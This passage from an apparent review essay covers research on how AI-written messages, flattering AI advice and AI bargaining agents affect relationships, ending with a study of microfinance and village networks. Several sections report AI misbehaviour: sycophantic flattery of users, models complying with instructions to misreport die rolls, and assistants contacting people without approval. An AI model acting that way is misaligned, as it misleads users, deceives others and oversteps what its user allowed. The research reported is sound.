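Khadpe and colleagues argue that this pattern arises because AI makes any message weaker evidence about its sender. They tested the idea on another 119 people, who rated how likely a warm person would be to write John's message and how likely a cold person would be. The researchers divided the first rating by the sum of the two, so a message that gives no evidence about John scores 0.5. The AI label moved the apology from 0.75 to 0.50 and the blame from 0.39 to 0.50. The shift for blame could be chance (p = 0.21), as could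 the slightly higher warmth of labelled brags and blames. The experiments are therefore good evidence that AI weakens an apology. They are poor evidence that it softens blame, which is better supported by an earlier study by Hohenstein and Jung, in which people whose conversation went badly put part of the blame on the AI and less on their partner.

Participants rarely took the label as a sign of bad character. When they explained why John had used AI, they most often said he needed help finding the words (73 of 145 coded reasons), and only 9 reasons reflected badly on his feelings for the other person. This fits a mild version of the argument that effort is a sign of care, since readers lost a reason to think John cared but few decided that he didn't.

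It is less clear whether people object to AI itself or to any outside help. In an experiment by the communication researcher Bingjie Liu and colleagues, 208 participants imagined that a close friend had used AI to help with a message. Ohio State University's *AI can help write a message to a friend* (2023) reports that they thought the friend had made less effort and viewed the relationship less favorably. It found no significant difference when the help came from another person instead, whether in perceived effort, satisfaction with the relationship, uncertainty about it or appropriateness. An experiment of this size could miss a modest difference. If the result holds, people dislike outside help with personal messages whether it comes from AI or a person, and AI's effect is to make that help available to more people.

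The penalty also depends heavily on the task. *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* (Claessens, Veitch and Everett, 2025) reports six preregistered studies in which 3,935 British participants judged people for handing tasks over to AI, from computer code and daily schedules to love letters, apologies and wedding vows. Participants criticised people far less for outsourcing practical tasks than social ones. For personal messages, they saw the AI user as less caring, less authentic, less trustworthy and lazier. According to the University of Kent, this happened even when the user finished the task personally, gave good reasons for using AI and was open about it.

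By this measure, the tenant who has AI draft an email about a leaking pipe risks little. The moved dinner is harder to classify, because it is a scheduling task that affects two friends. The kind of help also seems to matter. Zhu and Molnar describe a 2023 experiment by Glikson and Asscher in which people were less willing to forgive someone whose apology AI had helped to write, but minded much less if AI had only translated it or corrected the grammar. A family that exchanges AI-translated notes with its neighbours may therefore avoid most of this negative reaction.

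### Whether the penalty fades as use becomes normal

In ordinary life, senders can avoid being judged less favourably for using AI by not mentioning it. Zhu and Molnar's participants who heard nothing about AI judged Alex just as favourably as those who knew that Alex had written every word. Senders may still suffer psychologically. Consumer researchers writing in PsyPost report negative psychological effects on people who have AI ghostwrite their heartfelt messages.

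Readers seemed to have experience with AI. In late 2024, 45.7% of Zhu and Molnar's participants had used a chatbot in the previous two weeks to write or edit a message. They guessed that 42.4% of the US population had ever done so, but only 34.0% of the people close to them. People apparently think strangers are more likely to send AI-written messages than people they are close to.

The best available test of whether familiarity reduces the penalty for known AI use compares frequent AI users with other people. In The Conversation, Molnar describes two experiments with more than 1,300 participants. Those who used AI at least every other day penalised known AI use slightly less than those who rarely or never used it, but they were no more suspicious of messages whose source they didn't know. This is at most a weak sign that the penalty will fade, because heavy users differ from other people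 in many ways and a comparison at one point in time cannot show how a norm changes.

Normal use could also spread the penalty to people who write their own messages. Zhu and Molnar model a reader who is unsure of the source as averaging two impressions, weighted by p, the probability that AI wrote the message:

impression = (1 − p) × 0.39 + p × (−0.94)

Participants who knew that either source was possible rated Alex at 0.13, which corresponds to a p of about 19%. If readers came to think that half of such messages were AI-written, their impression of the sender would fall to −0.28, even if the sender had worked hard on every word. If the penalty for known AI use also halved, the impression would still be only about 0.06. So people could mind AI use less and still get less warmth from an unlabelled thank-you than they do today.

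Readers' guess of a 19% chance that AI wrote a message may be about right, although Zhu and Molnar consider it naive given how many people use AI for messages. People who use AI don't use it for every message. Participants had used it for messages on an average of 2.25 days out of 14, and probably not for everything they sent on those days. The stronger evidence of naivety is that readers who received no prompt behaved as if the chance were zero.

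Suspicion seems to be more widespread in dating. Blockchain Research Lab's *New Research on the Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a survey in which 26% of US singles had used AI to help with dating, more than four times the share a year earlier. Six in ten dating-app users believed they had read an AI-written message. People on dating apps have more reason to be wary than friends do, so these figures may be a poor guide to established ties.

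People could also come to see AI use differently. For *From Content to Strategy*, Wan and Hwang (2026) interviewed 26 people who had asked AI how to handle a relationship. A few would find it insincere if someone did the same with them, but most would take it as a sign of effort. One woman was moved almost to tears when she discovered that her mother had been asking AI how to talk to her. All 26 used AI this way themselves, so they had a motive to think well of it, but they may be right about the effort. Ohio State University describes later work by Liu in which people often put more effort into refining AI-assisted messages than into writing without AI. Readers who knew this might become more forgiving, although they would have no reason to forgive a message that an agent sent and its owner never read.

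### Clones that reply for their owner

An AI clone acts on a particular person's behalf and imitates them, using their posts and messages. In *Social Media Clones*, Liu, Shirvani and colleagues (2025) showed 32 users of Facebook, X and LinkedIn eight ideas for such clones. One clone would comment on and like friends' posts to keep its owner visible. Another would turn down invitations so that its owner could avoid an awkward conversation.

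Six of the study's users also each recruited three friends to chat with a GPT-4 chatbot that the researchers had set up to imitate the user. The six then read the chats. Participants thought clones could be convenient and comforting, but also that they threatened authenticity and gave everyone online a reason to be more sceptical. Jackie Liu and colleagues also found that users tended to make their own behaviour more like the clone's, so that friends would not notice a difference.

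If this happened outside interviews, a delegate would affect a friendship even in conversations it took no part in. Someone whose clone sends cheerful birthday wishes to two hundred people may feel obliged to be equally cheerful when meeting them. But participants were mostly responding to sketches of products, and people are poor at predicting how they will behave with a technology they have not used in daily life.

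### What an imagined friend leaves out

Alex and John are fictional, and participants know almost nothing about either of them except one message and how he wrote it. The experiments probably exaggerate the harm to established friendships, because old friends have other evidence of how much they care about each other. If a friend of ten years drove across the city last winter to help a woman with her flooded kitchen, she learns little new about him from an AI-written thank-you. The experiments could also understate the harm, because nobody feels betrayed by a character in a survey, whereas a woman who has kept a letter about her father's death for a year may feel betrayed when she learns that AI wrote it.

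Hohenstein and colleagues studied real rather than imagined people, but their pairs were strangers who talked for seven minutes and had no reason to expect to meet again. They could form impressions of each other but had no existing tie that could weaken. In the review *Human 2.0?*, the negative findings also come mainly from imagined scenarios, while results from people using AI in real time are more mixed. The choice of method may explain part of the disagreement between studies.

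Zhu and Molnar, like Khadpe and colleagues, compared an AI-assisted message with an identical message that had no AI label or that the sender had supposedly written alone. These experiments don't show how AI help affects the ties of people who would otherwise write badly or send nothing, because they didn't compare the AI-assisted message with a clumsy one or with no message.

Finally, participants rated a sender minutes after reading one message. The researchers did not observe whether anybody later called the sender back, helped him or stopped inviting him. These message experiments also did not test an AI agent acting on its own. Even in the version where Alex changed nothing in the email, he had decided to thank his friend and had asked for the email. If an agent sent the thanks unprompted, Alex would not have made even that decision, so the penalty for known delegation could well be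 larger than any of these figures.

### Advice from an AI that flatters

When people ask AI for advice about a partner or friend, the other person may never see anything the AI wrote. The effect on the relationship then depends on what the user does with the advice and whether talking to AI changes how the user feels about talking to people. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five preregistered studies of the second possibility, with 3,075 US participants.

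AI systems often agree with their users more than the facts justify, which researchers call sycophancy. Ibrahim and colleagues set up two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The flattering version supported the user's views and reasoning. The neutral version presented several perspectives, and a second pass over its answers removed any leftover praise. Some of the studies also used a challenging version, which questioned the user's views.

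The first two studies examined what people want from AI and from those close to them. When 228 participants described a personal problem, they valued emotional support (d = 0.77) and reassurance about their own worth (d = 0.64) much more from someone close to them than from AI. They had no clear preference for where practical information came from. A further 391 participants then discussed a problem with either a flattering or a neutral AI. The flattering AI gave them more emotional support (d = 0.54) and reassurance (d = 0.73), which people had said they wanted from friends and family, but no more useful information.

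In the third study, 592 people named someone they would normally confide in, discussed their problem with AI, and then predicted how a conversation with that person would go. Those who used the flattering version expected to need slightly more effort to be understood (d = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26). Flattery could therefore lead people to seek fewer of the second opinions that Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno proposed to track, although the study measured expectations and did not observe what participants did afterwards.

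The fourth study lasted three weeks and had 1,364 participants. Those given an AI had twelve conversations with it, each at least seven turns long, on topics such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. The table compares the flattering AI with the neutral one.

| Outcome | Flattering AI compared with neutral AI |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction with real social contact (1 to 7) | Lower: 5.51 against 5.70 (d = 0.20) |
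| Time spent with other people | No detectable difference (d = −0.03) |
| Feeling understood by other people | No detectable difference (d = −0.08) |
| Lead of close friends and family over AI as a source of advice | 0.37 points smaller (d = 0.19) |
| Lead of people over AI in making the user feel understood | 0.13 points against 0.56 |

Satisfaction fell by only a fifth of a point on a seven-point scale, though this happened after just three weeks. Participants saw other people as much as before and felt just as understood by them, but they enjoyed the contact less. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the AI raised the standard by which participants judged their friends. In their analysis, 41% of the drop in satisfaction is explained by a narrower gap between how understood participants felt by people and by the AI. That figure is less certain than the drop itself, because the researchers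 randomised the AI's style but not how understood people felt. Someone who had a bad week with friends might report both low satisfaction and a narrow gap.

Ibrahim and colleagues separately tested, with 1,099 people, whether complaining about a friend to a flattering AI made participants think worse of the friend. One conversation neither increased blame of the other person nor made participants worse at seeing that person's side. Cheng and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026) had found that a conversation with flattering AI left people less willing to consider their own part in a conflict and to repair it. Both results can be true, since a man who has quarrelled with his sister may feel surer that he did nothing wrong, and not call her, without thinking any worse of her.

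The trial provides less evidence on whether people should ask AI for advice at all. A fourth group used no AI, but its members completed only the first and last surveys, and the satisfaction result comes from comparing the two AIs. Flattery may have lowered satisfaction, or neutral advice may have raised it. The researchers also chose topics in which the user was doing or considering something unwise, because flattery would matter most there. The effects would presumably have been smaller for questions such as where to take a friend for her birthday. On the other hand, the AI forgot each conversation when it ended, whereas many commercial products remember their users and may come to seem more understanding over months.

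Users may not choose the version that is best for their friendships. In the fifth study, 500 people talked briefly to all three versions without knowing which was which, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one, compared with the third expected by chance. Participants were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. In the three-week trial, the harmful effects were much the same for people with strong social networks as for people with weak ones.

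### What users say about AI advice

Users give a more favourable account. About half of Wan and Hwang's 26 interviewees said AI advice had little or no effect on their relationships, and the other half said it had helped. One young woman had lost all her money to a scam while living away from home, and thought her parents blamed her. AI suggested they were worried about her. She told them how their reaction had made her feel, the tension eased, and she has told them more about her life since. A blind man whose parents kept him from his grandfather's funeral had believed they saw him as a burden. AI suggested they feared the crowd and his grief would be too much for him, and he says this brought him closer to his family.

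In these cases the AI's answers supported the other person, whereas the flattering version in the trial favoured the user. Several interviewees had turned to AI because their friends always took their side. They may have been lucky in the answers they got, or asked in a way that invited disagreement. They may also have mistaken agreement for neutrality, since people find it hard to notice bias in their own favour. Ibrahim and colleagues cite an analysis of real conversations that found sycophancy was most common in advice about relationships.

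The interviewees let AI write polite messages to employers and tutors, but with partners, friends and family they used its ideas and their own words, because its phrasing sounded like a machine. This matches the distinction Claessens and colleagues found between practical and personal tasks. The penalty for AI-written thanks and apologies may therefore affect close ties less often than the experiments suggest.

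One interviewee said he asked AI for help partly because when he asked people, "I feel embarrassed, like I owe them a favor". He felt no such debt to AI. In Coleman's account, communities are built on debts of this kind. The same man credits AI with teaching him to read his girlfriend's hints, and believes he would not be with her otherwise. AI advice may therefore have helped him keep a partner while reducing his small obligations to friends, but an interview about his relationship would record only the benefit.

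People who found the advice helpful tended to use it less over time, partly because they had learned to manage without it. Those who expect AI to strengthen ties would predict this, and it runs against the fear that users will come to depend on AI to speak for them. But Wan and Hwang recruited people aged 19 to 30, most of them Chinese, through social media and personal contacts, and anyone whose relationship had ended after bad advice had less reason to volunteer. The parents and the girlfriend did not give their side, and some interviewees suspected that AI's tendency to suggest compromise had hidden problems that a quarrel would have exposed.

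Studies of AI companions report more negative results, but they concern a different use. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were more engaged with the chatbots at the follow-up spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others reported lower well-being. In the trial of flattering advice, by contrast, time with others did not change. The companion study did not randomly assign people to use chatbots, and it measured time with others only at the follow-up, so loneliness may have led users to the chatbots.

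## Experiments on agents that bargain and choose on people's behalf

Experiments on AI delegates nearly always measure the financial result but rarely measure what each side thinks of the other afterwards. When an agent haggles over a bicycle, for example, it is easy to compare the price with what the person it represents would have got without it. Haggling also shapes each side's opinion of the other, which affects whether they will deal with each other again.

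### What a negotiation yields besides a price

Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu (2006), in *What do people value when they negotiate?*, asked 103 students, members of the public and professional negotiators what had mattered to them in recent negotiations. Half of them did not mention the tangible terms of the deal at all. From the answers, the researchers developed the Subjective Value Inventory, a set of 16 questions that people answer on a scale from 1 to 7. It has four parts:

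| Feelings about | Sample question |
|---|---|
| The outcome | "Did you feel like you forfeited or 'lost' in this negotiation?" |
| Oneself | "Did you behave according to your own principles and values?" |
| The process | "Do you feel your counterpart(s) listened to your concerns?" |
| The relationship | "Did the negotiation make you trust your counterpart(s)?" |

To test the inventory, 104 business students bargained in pairs over the sale of some recycling equipment and then filled it in. Weeks later, they rated their former opponents as possible teammates for an exercise that counted towards their grades. Students who had felt better about the negotiation were more willing to team up with the same person, with each extra standard deviation of subjective value predicting 0.42 standard deviations more willingness. The number of points a student had won had no detectable relationship with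 willingness (0.05). *The objective value of subjective value* (Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft, 2010) reports a later two-round experiment in which good feelings after the first round also predicted better economic results in the second.

These studies did not randomise how people felt, so a pleasant or competent opponent may explain both the good feelings and the wish to meet again. Still, they suggest that a delegate could win its owner a better price without making a second deal more likely.

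Some of the questions would also be hard to answer after a delegate has done the bargaining. The couple buying the bicycle cannot say whether the seller listened to their concerns, because the seller never heard any. The inventory lets people answer "not applicable", and researchers studying delegates might learn as much from how often people choose that answer as from their scores.

### Instructing a machine in advance

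Before language models, people who wanted a machine to bargain for them usually had to tell it what to do in each case. *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented* (De Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2018) reports four experiments on how giving such instructions changes people's choices.

In the first experiment, 197 online workers each decided how many of 20 lottery tickets to offer a stranger in two games. In the ultimatum game, if the stranger refuses the offer, neither side gets anything. In the impunity game, a stranger who refuses gets nothing, but the person who made the offer keeps their share. Some participants made their offers directly, while others programmed an agent to make them. The researchers told participants that the stranger was either playing in person or had an agent too.

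Participants who programmed an agent offered 7.22 tickets on average, and those who played directly offered 6.39. But participants offered less to a stranger's agent (6.34) than to a stranger playing in person (7.27). If the two effects are additive, they roughly cancel when both sides use agents, as in the bicycle example.

In the second experiment, 198 people received an unfair offer of 2 or 3 tickets out of 20. Those playing directly accepted it 62% of the time, while those who had programmed an agent accepted it 39% of the time. This fits the first result, since someone who cares more about equal shares will offer more and reject more low offers.

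In the third experiment, a new group had no agent but had to state in advance which offers they would accept. They accepted 46% of unfair offers, almost the same as people with agents (45%) and fewer than people who played directly (60%). This showed that the agent itself did not cause the lower acceptance rate. De Melo and colleagues argue that people who must decide on every possible offer in advance need a rule that covers all of them, and a fairness norm provides one. Someone who has just been offered 3 tickets need only consider whether 3 is better than nothing.

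Deciding in advance can also prevent a deal. In the fourth experiment, 96 people sold mobile phones to a buyer who barely made concessions. Of those with agents, 23% reached a deal, compared with 44% of those who negotiated directly, and sellers without a deal lost their chance of a prize. Standing firm may be reasonable against an unfair stranger, but with a neighbour who is short of money this month, a rule fixed in advance could end an arrangement that a conversation would have saved.

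The same three researchers found a similar effect on cooperation in *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (2019). People programmed self-driving cars to cooperate more than they would have at the wheel, because programming made the immediate selfish reward less prominent. The study had 1,225 volunteers, according to Verdict. Cosmos' *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition* reports that the effect persisted when people could reprogram their cars along the way, and that they did so in response to how others behaved.

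In their second experiment, de Melo and colleagues asked participants eight questions about how they felt towards the other player, such as whether they could imagine the player as a neighbour or close friend. They report that people who programmed agents felt more distant, with an average of 3.20 out of 7 compared with 2.70. However, seven of the eight questions measure closeness, and the article describes averaging the answers but does not mention reversing any. If the researchers did not reverse them, the higher score means that people with agents felt closer. This reading is also more plausible, since few people would report so little distance from an anonymous stranger. In either case, the other player was a computer script, so no relationship could form.

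The lower offers to other people's agents fit a wider pattern called the machine penalty, in which people cooperate less with machines than with humans. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (2026) reports that agents built on language models avoid the penalty if they behave fairly, but not if they behave selfishly or altruistically. If this also applies to agents acting on someone's behalf, people may offer less to an agent whose owner tells it to take whatever it can get.

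### Groups that face a loss together

Tenants who share solar panels and a battery have to limit how much power each draws, or the battery runs out for everyone. Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022), in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, give this as an example of a problem people might leave to agents. In their experiment, groups of six played a game in which each member had 40 units of money and paid 0, 2 or 4 into a common pot in each of ten rounds. If the pot reached 120, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, everyone had a 90% chance of losing what they had left.

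| Who played | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|
| People only | 8 of 12 (67%) |
| Agents that participants picked from five types | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| Agents that participants set up themselves | 7 of 8 (88%) |
| Three people and three agents | 11 of 16 (69%) |

Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that an agent commits its owner to a plan. A person who sees others hold back in the fourth round may stop paying for fear of being exploited, while the agent carries on as instructed. This explanation is plausible, but with so few groups, the difference in success could easily be due to chance. Payoffs were also more unequal when agents played, which could cause resentment among real neighbours.

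In the mixed groups that failed, 80% of the human players thought that the people had contributed more than the agents, although the agents had contributed very slightly more. This hints that people may blame agents when a group fails, but it comes from only 15 people. Blaming agents might protect friendships if nobody knew who owned which agent, but tenants would probably know whose agent had drained the battery. The experiment could not test this, because players were anonymous and the researchers did not measure how they felt about each other afterwards.

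### Vague goals and dishonesty

The agents in these experiments followed explicit rules. People using a current AI system can instead tell it to get a good price and let it choose the methods. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested how the form of the instruction affects honesty.

Participants watched die rolls in private and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine report for them, after instructing it in one of three ways. The table shows roughly what share of the 597 people in the first study were completely honest.

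| How participants reported the rolls | Completely honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number on the die | 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 15% |

A second study, with 801 people, found similar results among those who chose to delegate. The last figure probably overstates the problem, because the researchers counted every setting short of full accuracy as at least partial cheating. Someone who moved the dial by one notch may not have thought of it as lying.

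Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by suggesting that people find it morally uncomfortable to ask for a lie. To cheat with a rule, a participant has to tell the machine to report a six when the die shows a one, whereas a participant using a dial only has to set it toward profit. In the bicycle example, the couple might hesitate to tell their agent to invent a rival seller with a lower price, but if they tell it to pay as little as possible, it may invent one anyway.

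An explicit instruction therefore makes people think about what is fair and leaves them less room to deny what they asked for. Even so, a quarter of the people who wrote rules cheated. The two sets of experiments also differ in who gets hurt. De Melo and colleagues' participants believed they were dividing tickets with a person, whereas the participants who misreported a die roll were not dealing with anyone else. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) still lists the effect of delegation on cooperation and honesty as an open question. Habits may change too. Mell, Lucas and Gratch report that dealing with an artificial agent can greatly alter which bargaining tactics people endorse.

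When people instruct an agent in ordinary language, they seem to behave more as they do when writing rules than when setting a dial. About a quarter of the instructions written by 390 people asked for cheating, and there was no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more often than they asked human agents. The agents' responses differed much more. About half of the human agents refused to cheat fully, even though refusing lost them money, while the AI models overwhelmingly complied. Task-specific prohibitions reduced the models' cheating but usually did not eliminate it. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are old by the standards of late 2026, so current ones may refuse more often. The comparison still suggests that a human go-between can protect the other side by refusing to cheat. A letting agent who won't lie for a landlord protects the tenant, and perhaps also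 the landlord's future relationship with the tenant.

Vague instructions can also lead an agent to contact people when its owner did not want it to. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants on errands in a simulated world, with instructions such as "see what Dana thinks", when the user had not approved sending anything. With only basic instructions, three AI models avoided unapproved contact in 45% to 68% of these runs. One assistant decided to write to a landlord the user had only been complaining about. An assistant made by Wajo avoided unapproved contact in 93% of runs, and in 91% with its safeguards switched off, so most of the improvement came from other parts of the software Wajo had built around the model. Wajo ran the test and sells the assistant, so it has a commercial interest in this result. It also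 designed the errands to provoke mistakes, which would presumably be rarer in ordinary use. All the recipients were simulated, so the test could not show whether an unwanted email would harm a relationship.

### Adviser, coach or delegate

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of help from the same AI model. The 243 participants, in 81 groups of three, traded coloured chips. Players placed different private values on the colours, so a trade could benefit both sides. Every group played three games, one with each kind of help, and players decided on every turn whether to use it.

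The table shows group gains as a share of the maximum possible. In an earlier experiment, groups without AI reached 0.537.

| AI help | What the AI did | Players who would choose it again | Change in group gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Suggested a move, which the player could change | 44.0% | +0.006 |
| Coach | Commented on the player's own planned move | 15.2% | +0.026 |
| Delegate | Made the move, with no veto | 19.3% | +0.084 |

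The remaining 21.4% wanted no AI. Players' preference for the adviser matches surveys in which people are more willing to have AI advise them than act for them. The delegate seemed to earn players the most, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Its advantage over groups without AI would be statistically significant if it were the only comparison (p = 0.033), but it is not after correcting for tests of three kinds of help (p = 0.10).

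Zhu and colleagues attribute the delegate's advantage to how players in the other games used the AI's suggestions. The AI tended to propose trades of 12 or 13 chips, while people proposed about 10. Among players who asked the adviser for an offer, 29.4% changed it, more often reducing it than increasing it. Only 30.5% of players changed their offer after hearing from the coach. Time pressure may explain part of the result, because the AI took about 10 of the 60 seconds in a turn, leaving players less time to consider its suggestions.

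The experiment showed no sign that delegates did well by exploiting players who bargained for themselves. In the delegate games, players who never used AI to make an offer gained 21.6% more than players in the groups without AI, and slightly more than those who used the delegate. But these players had chosen not to use AI, and may have been better at bargaining. In the adviser games, AI-assisted offers were about as common and as valuable as in the delegate games, but players who made their own offers gained nothing from them. The benefit to players who did not use AI is therefore uncertain (p = 0.054 before correction).

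The experiment did not measure whether players trusted each other or wanted to trade again. Players appeared under names such as Bear and Bird, and nobody could see who was using AI. Zhu and colleagues think that the small, even swaps people favoured may help to build trust, which delegates would sacrifice for larger gains. That may be true of coworkers who bargain every month, but a cautious player who did not care about trust would also prefer such swaps. If players knew they were facing a machine, they might offer less, as players did in de Melo and colleagues' first experiment, and the gains might shrink.

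### Agents on both sides

Some companies already let AI bargain with people. Pactum's AI agents negotiate with Walmart's suppliers and, according to *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, close deals in days rather than weeks or months. If suppliers start using their own agents in response, the result may depend on which side has the better model.

*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) had language models bargain with each other over consumer goods, one for the buyer and one for the seller. Some models got significantly better deals for their side than others, and some agents overspent or accepted unreasonable terms. The buyers and sellers were imaginary, so the experiment could not measure how using agents affects the relationship between them.

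In Anthropic's Project Deal (2026), Claude agents bought and sold belongings on behalf of 69 employees in an office marketplace and made 186 deals. Because the participants were coworkers, the experiment came closer to ordinary life. When Anthropic compared models, people represented by the stronger one got better terms, but those with the weaker one did not seem to notice and rated their deals about as fair as the others did.

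This could be good for relationships in the short run, since people don't resent a disadvantage they can't see. It could do more harm later if one colleague discovers that another has been paying for a better agent. Anthropic's results cover deals, prices and perceived fairness, but not whether colleagues' trust in each other changed. Employees of an AI company may also be unusually willing to let agents trade for them.

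### Small contacts that disappear

An agent that buys or books something can also remove a conversation unrelated to the price. In *Is Efficiency Overrated?* (2014), the psychologists Gillian Sandstrom and Elizabeth Dunn studied such conversations by randomly assigning 60 coffee shop customers to two groups. They asked one group to smile, make eye contact and have a brief conversation with the barista, and the other to order as efficiently as possible. The customers who had chatted were in a better mood and felt a stronger sense of belonging.

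The experiment had no group that ordered as usual, so it cannot show whether chatting improved people's mood or hurrying made it worse. This matters for AI agents because a customer who normally says little loses less by having an agent order. In a later field experiment by Gul Gunaydin and colleagues, published in 2021, commuters in Turkey who greeted or thanked their shuttle driver, or wished him well, felt better than those who did not.

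People who let an agent handle every small exchange might give up contacts they would have enjoyed, even though many would say they don't want them. In *Mistakenly Seeking Solitude* (2014), Nicholas Epley and Juliana Schroeder asked train and bus commuters in Chicago to talk to a stranger. Those who did had a more pleasant journey than commuters who sat alone, although other commuters predicted the opposite.

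Commuters enjoyed these conversations on average, but not everyone may. Someone who stammers may dread ordering coffee, and a plumber in the middle of a job may prefer a written booking to a phone call. A chat on a train is also very different from forty minutes on the phone to an electricity company. These experiments measured how people felt shortly afterwards, not whether they became acquaintances. A weak tie with a barista presumably takes many visits to form, so we can learn little about this from a single conversation.

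How much contact an agent removes also depends on what it arranges. If it books a plumber, the couple lose the phone call but still meet him when he comes to mend the pipe. If it orders groceries for delivery, they may no longer see the shopkeeper at all.

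## What happened to ties when formal lenders arrived in Indian communities

The arrival of microfinance companies, which make small loans to poor households, provides some of the best evidence on what happens to a neighbourhood when many residents stop needing each other for something. Experiments on a single message or deal cannot show this. In much of India, people short of cash, rice or kerosene used to borrow from each other, but when a lender arrived, some no longer had to. In *Changes in Social Network Structure in Response to Exposure to Formal Credit*, Banerjee, Breza and colleagues (2024) studied how this affected ties across whole communities, including ties between people who had little use for the lender.

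### Villages in Karnataka and neighbourhoods in Hyderabad

In 2006, a lender called BSS gave the researchers a list of 75 villages in the state of Karnataka where it planned to start lending. The researchers surveyed the villages before lending began and again in 2012, when they counted 16,476 households. They asked adults about 12 kinds of interaction, such as visiting someone's home, borrowing money or rice, asking for advice and going to pray together. They counted two households as tied if any of their members interacted with each other in at least one of these ways.

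BSS had reached 43 villages when a crisis in Indian microfinance stopped its expansion, leaving 32 villages for comparison. In *Formal Markets and Informal Networks*, one of the researchers calls this opportunity serendipitous. BSS did not pick the 43 villages at random, and they were larger than the other 32. The researchers adjusted for size and other differences, but their difference-in-differences estimate still assumes that, without BSS, ties would have changed by the same amount in both groups.

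In Hyderabad, another lender, Spandana, randomly chose 52 of 104 neighbourhoods to enter in 2006 and entered the rest two years later. The same crisis ended its lending in 2010. The researchers surveyed ties there only once, in 2012, so they compared neighbourhoods with about four years of lending to neighbourhoods with a year and a half. They also had to estimate parts of the network from incomplete data.

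### Fewer ties, even between people unlikely to borrow

The chance that any two households had a tie fell by 11% in the Karnataka villages that BSS entered (p = 0.077) and by 22% in the Hyderabad neighbourhoods with longer access (p = 0.062). Both estimates are imprecise, and the Karnataka one is compatible with anything from roughly no loss to a loss of nearly a quarter. But the researchers had formed their hypotheses from the Karnataka results before they looked at the Hyderabad networks, and finding a similar fall there makes chance a less likely explanation.

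In the villages that BSS entered, 18.5% of households took out a loan. If only borrowers had lost ties, they would have had to lose 47% of them to produce the overall fall, which Banerjee and colleagues consider implausible. To see who else lost ties, they needed to estimate which households in the villages without a lender would have borrowed if BSS had come. They trained a statistical model on the villages with a lender, using predictors such as whether a household had a woman of eligible age and how close it was to the teachers and shopkeepers whom BSS told first. They then used it to sort households in every village into likely and unlikely borrowers.

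| Pair of households in Karnataka | Change in the chance that an existing tie survived | Change in the chance that a new tie formed |
|---|---|---|
| Two unlikely borrowers | −5.8 points (p = 0.002) | −2.3 points (p = 0.006) |
| One likely and one unlikely borrower | −4.9 points (p = 0.014) | −1.6 points (p = 0.015) |
| Two likely borrowers | −1.9 points (p = 0.36) | −1.4 points (p = 0.10) |

Without a lender, 48.2% of existing ties between unlikely borrowers survived. With one, the share was 5.8 points lower, so about one in eight of the ties that would otherwise have survived was lost. The evidence that these ties declined is good, but the evidence that they declined more than ties between likely borrowers is weaker (p = 0.086, or 0.29 after adjusting for other differences). In Hyderabad, ties between unlikely borrowers also became rarer (p = 0.004), and other ties declined by about as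 much.

A weak point in the Karnataka evidence is how households were sorted into likely and unlikely borrowers. The model labelled about 33% of households as likely borrowers in villages with a lender and 54% in villages without one, so the groups may not be strictly comparable. A simpler model without this imbalance gave similar results. Some unlikely borrowers also took loans, though much smaller ones on average. The main results held for pairs in which neither household had borrowed, but this check is only suggestive because households chose whether to borrow.

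In Karnataka, people lost ties based on advice as well as ties based on lending. Between unlikely borrowers, advice ties were 5.0 points less likely to survive (p = 0.006), and ties based on lending money or goods were 5.2 points less likely to survive (p = 0.014). A household that stopped borrowing rice from a neighbour may also have stopped hearing that neighbour's opinion of the local school.

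The results from Hyderabad are less consistent. Unlikely borrowers reported fewer financial ties (p = 0.01), but the drop in their other ties could be due to chance (p = 0.10). Likely borrowers reported about 0.46 more non-financial ties per household (p = 0.045), but the estimated network suggests that ties between likely borrowers became rarer, so it is unclear whether borrowers lost or gained ties overall.

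Unlikely borrowers also lost informal credit. In Karnataka, their loans from friends fell by 562 rupees on average (p = 0.089). Their loans from self-help groups, in which women lend to each other, fell by 845 rupees (p = 0.029). In Hyderabad, their loans from friends did not detectably change, but they borrowed less from self-help groups (p = 0.021) and perhaps from moneylenders (p = 0.071).

Households unlikely to borrow also became less able to maintain their spending when their income fell. When such a household in Hyderabad lost 100 rupees of income, it cut its non-food spending by about 6 rupees in the neighbourhoods that Spandana entered later and by about 13 rupees in those it entered first (p = 0.022 for the difference). Likely borrowers showed no detectable change. The researchers do not attribute all of the difference to lost ties, because borrowers may, for example, have become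 less willing to contribute to a community fund for the poor.

### How people who never borrow can lose ties

Two households that don't borrow from the lender still need each other, and if borrowers have withdrawn, they might be expected to hold on to each other more tightly. Banerjee and colleagues explain why the opposite could happen with a model in which people keep up their ties by running into each other, for instance at a tea shop:

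1. Each person decides how often to go. Going takes time, but people enjoy it for its own sake and for the company.
2. Two people meet only if both happen to be there. They can't choose whom they will meet.
3. Friends who meet stay friends, and friends who don't meet lose touch. Strangers who meet become friends if both want to.
4. A lender arrives. Borrowers have less need of other people's help, so they go less often.
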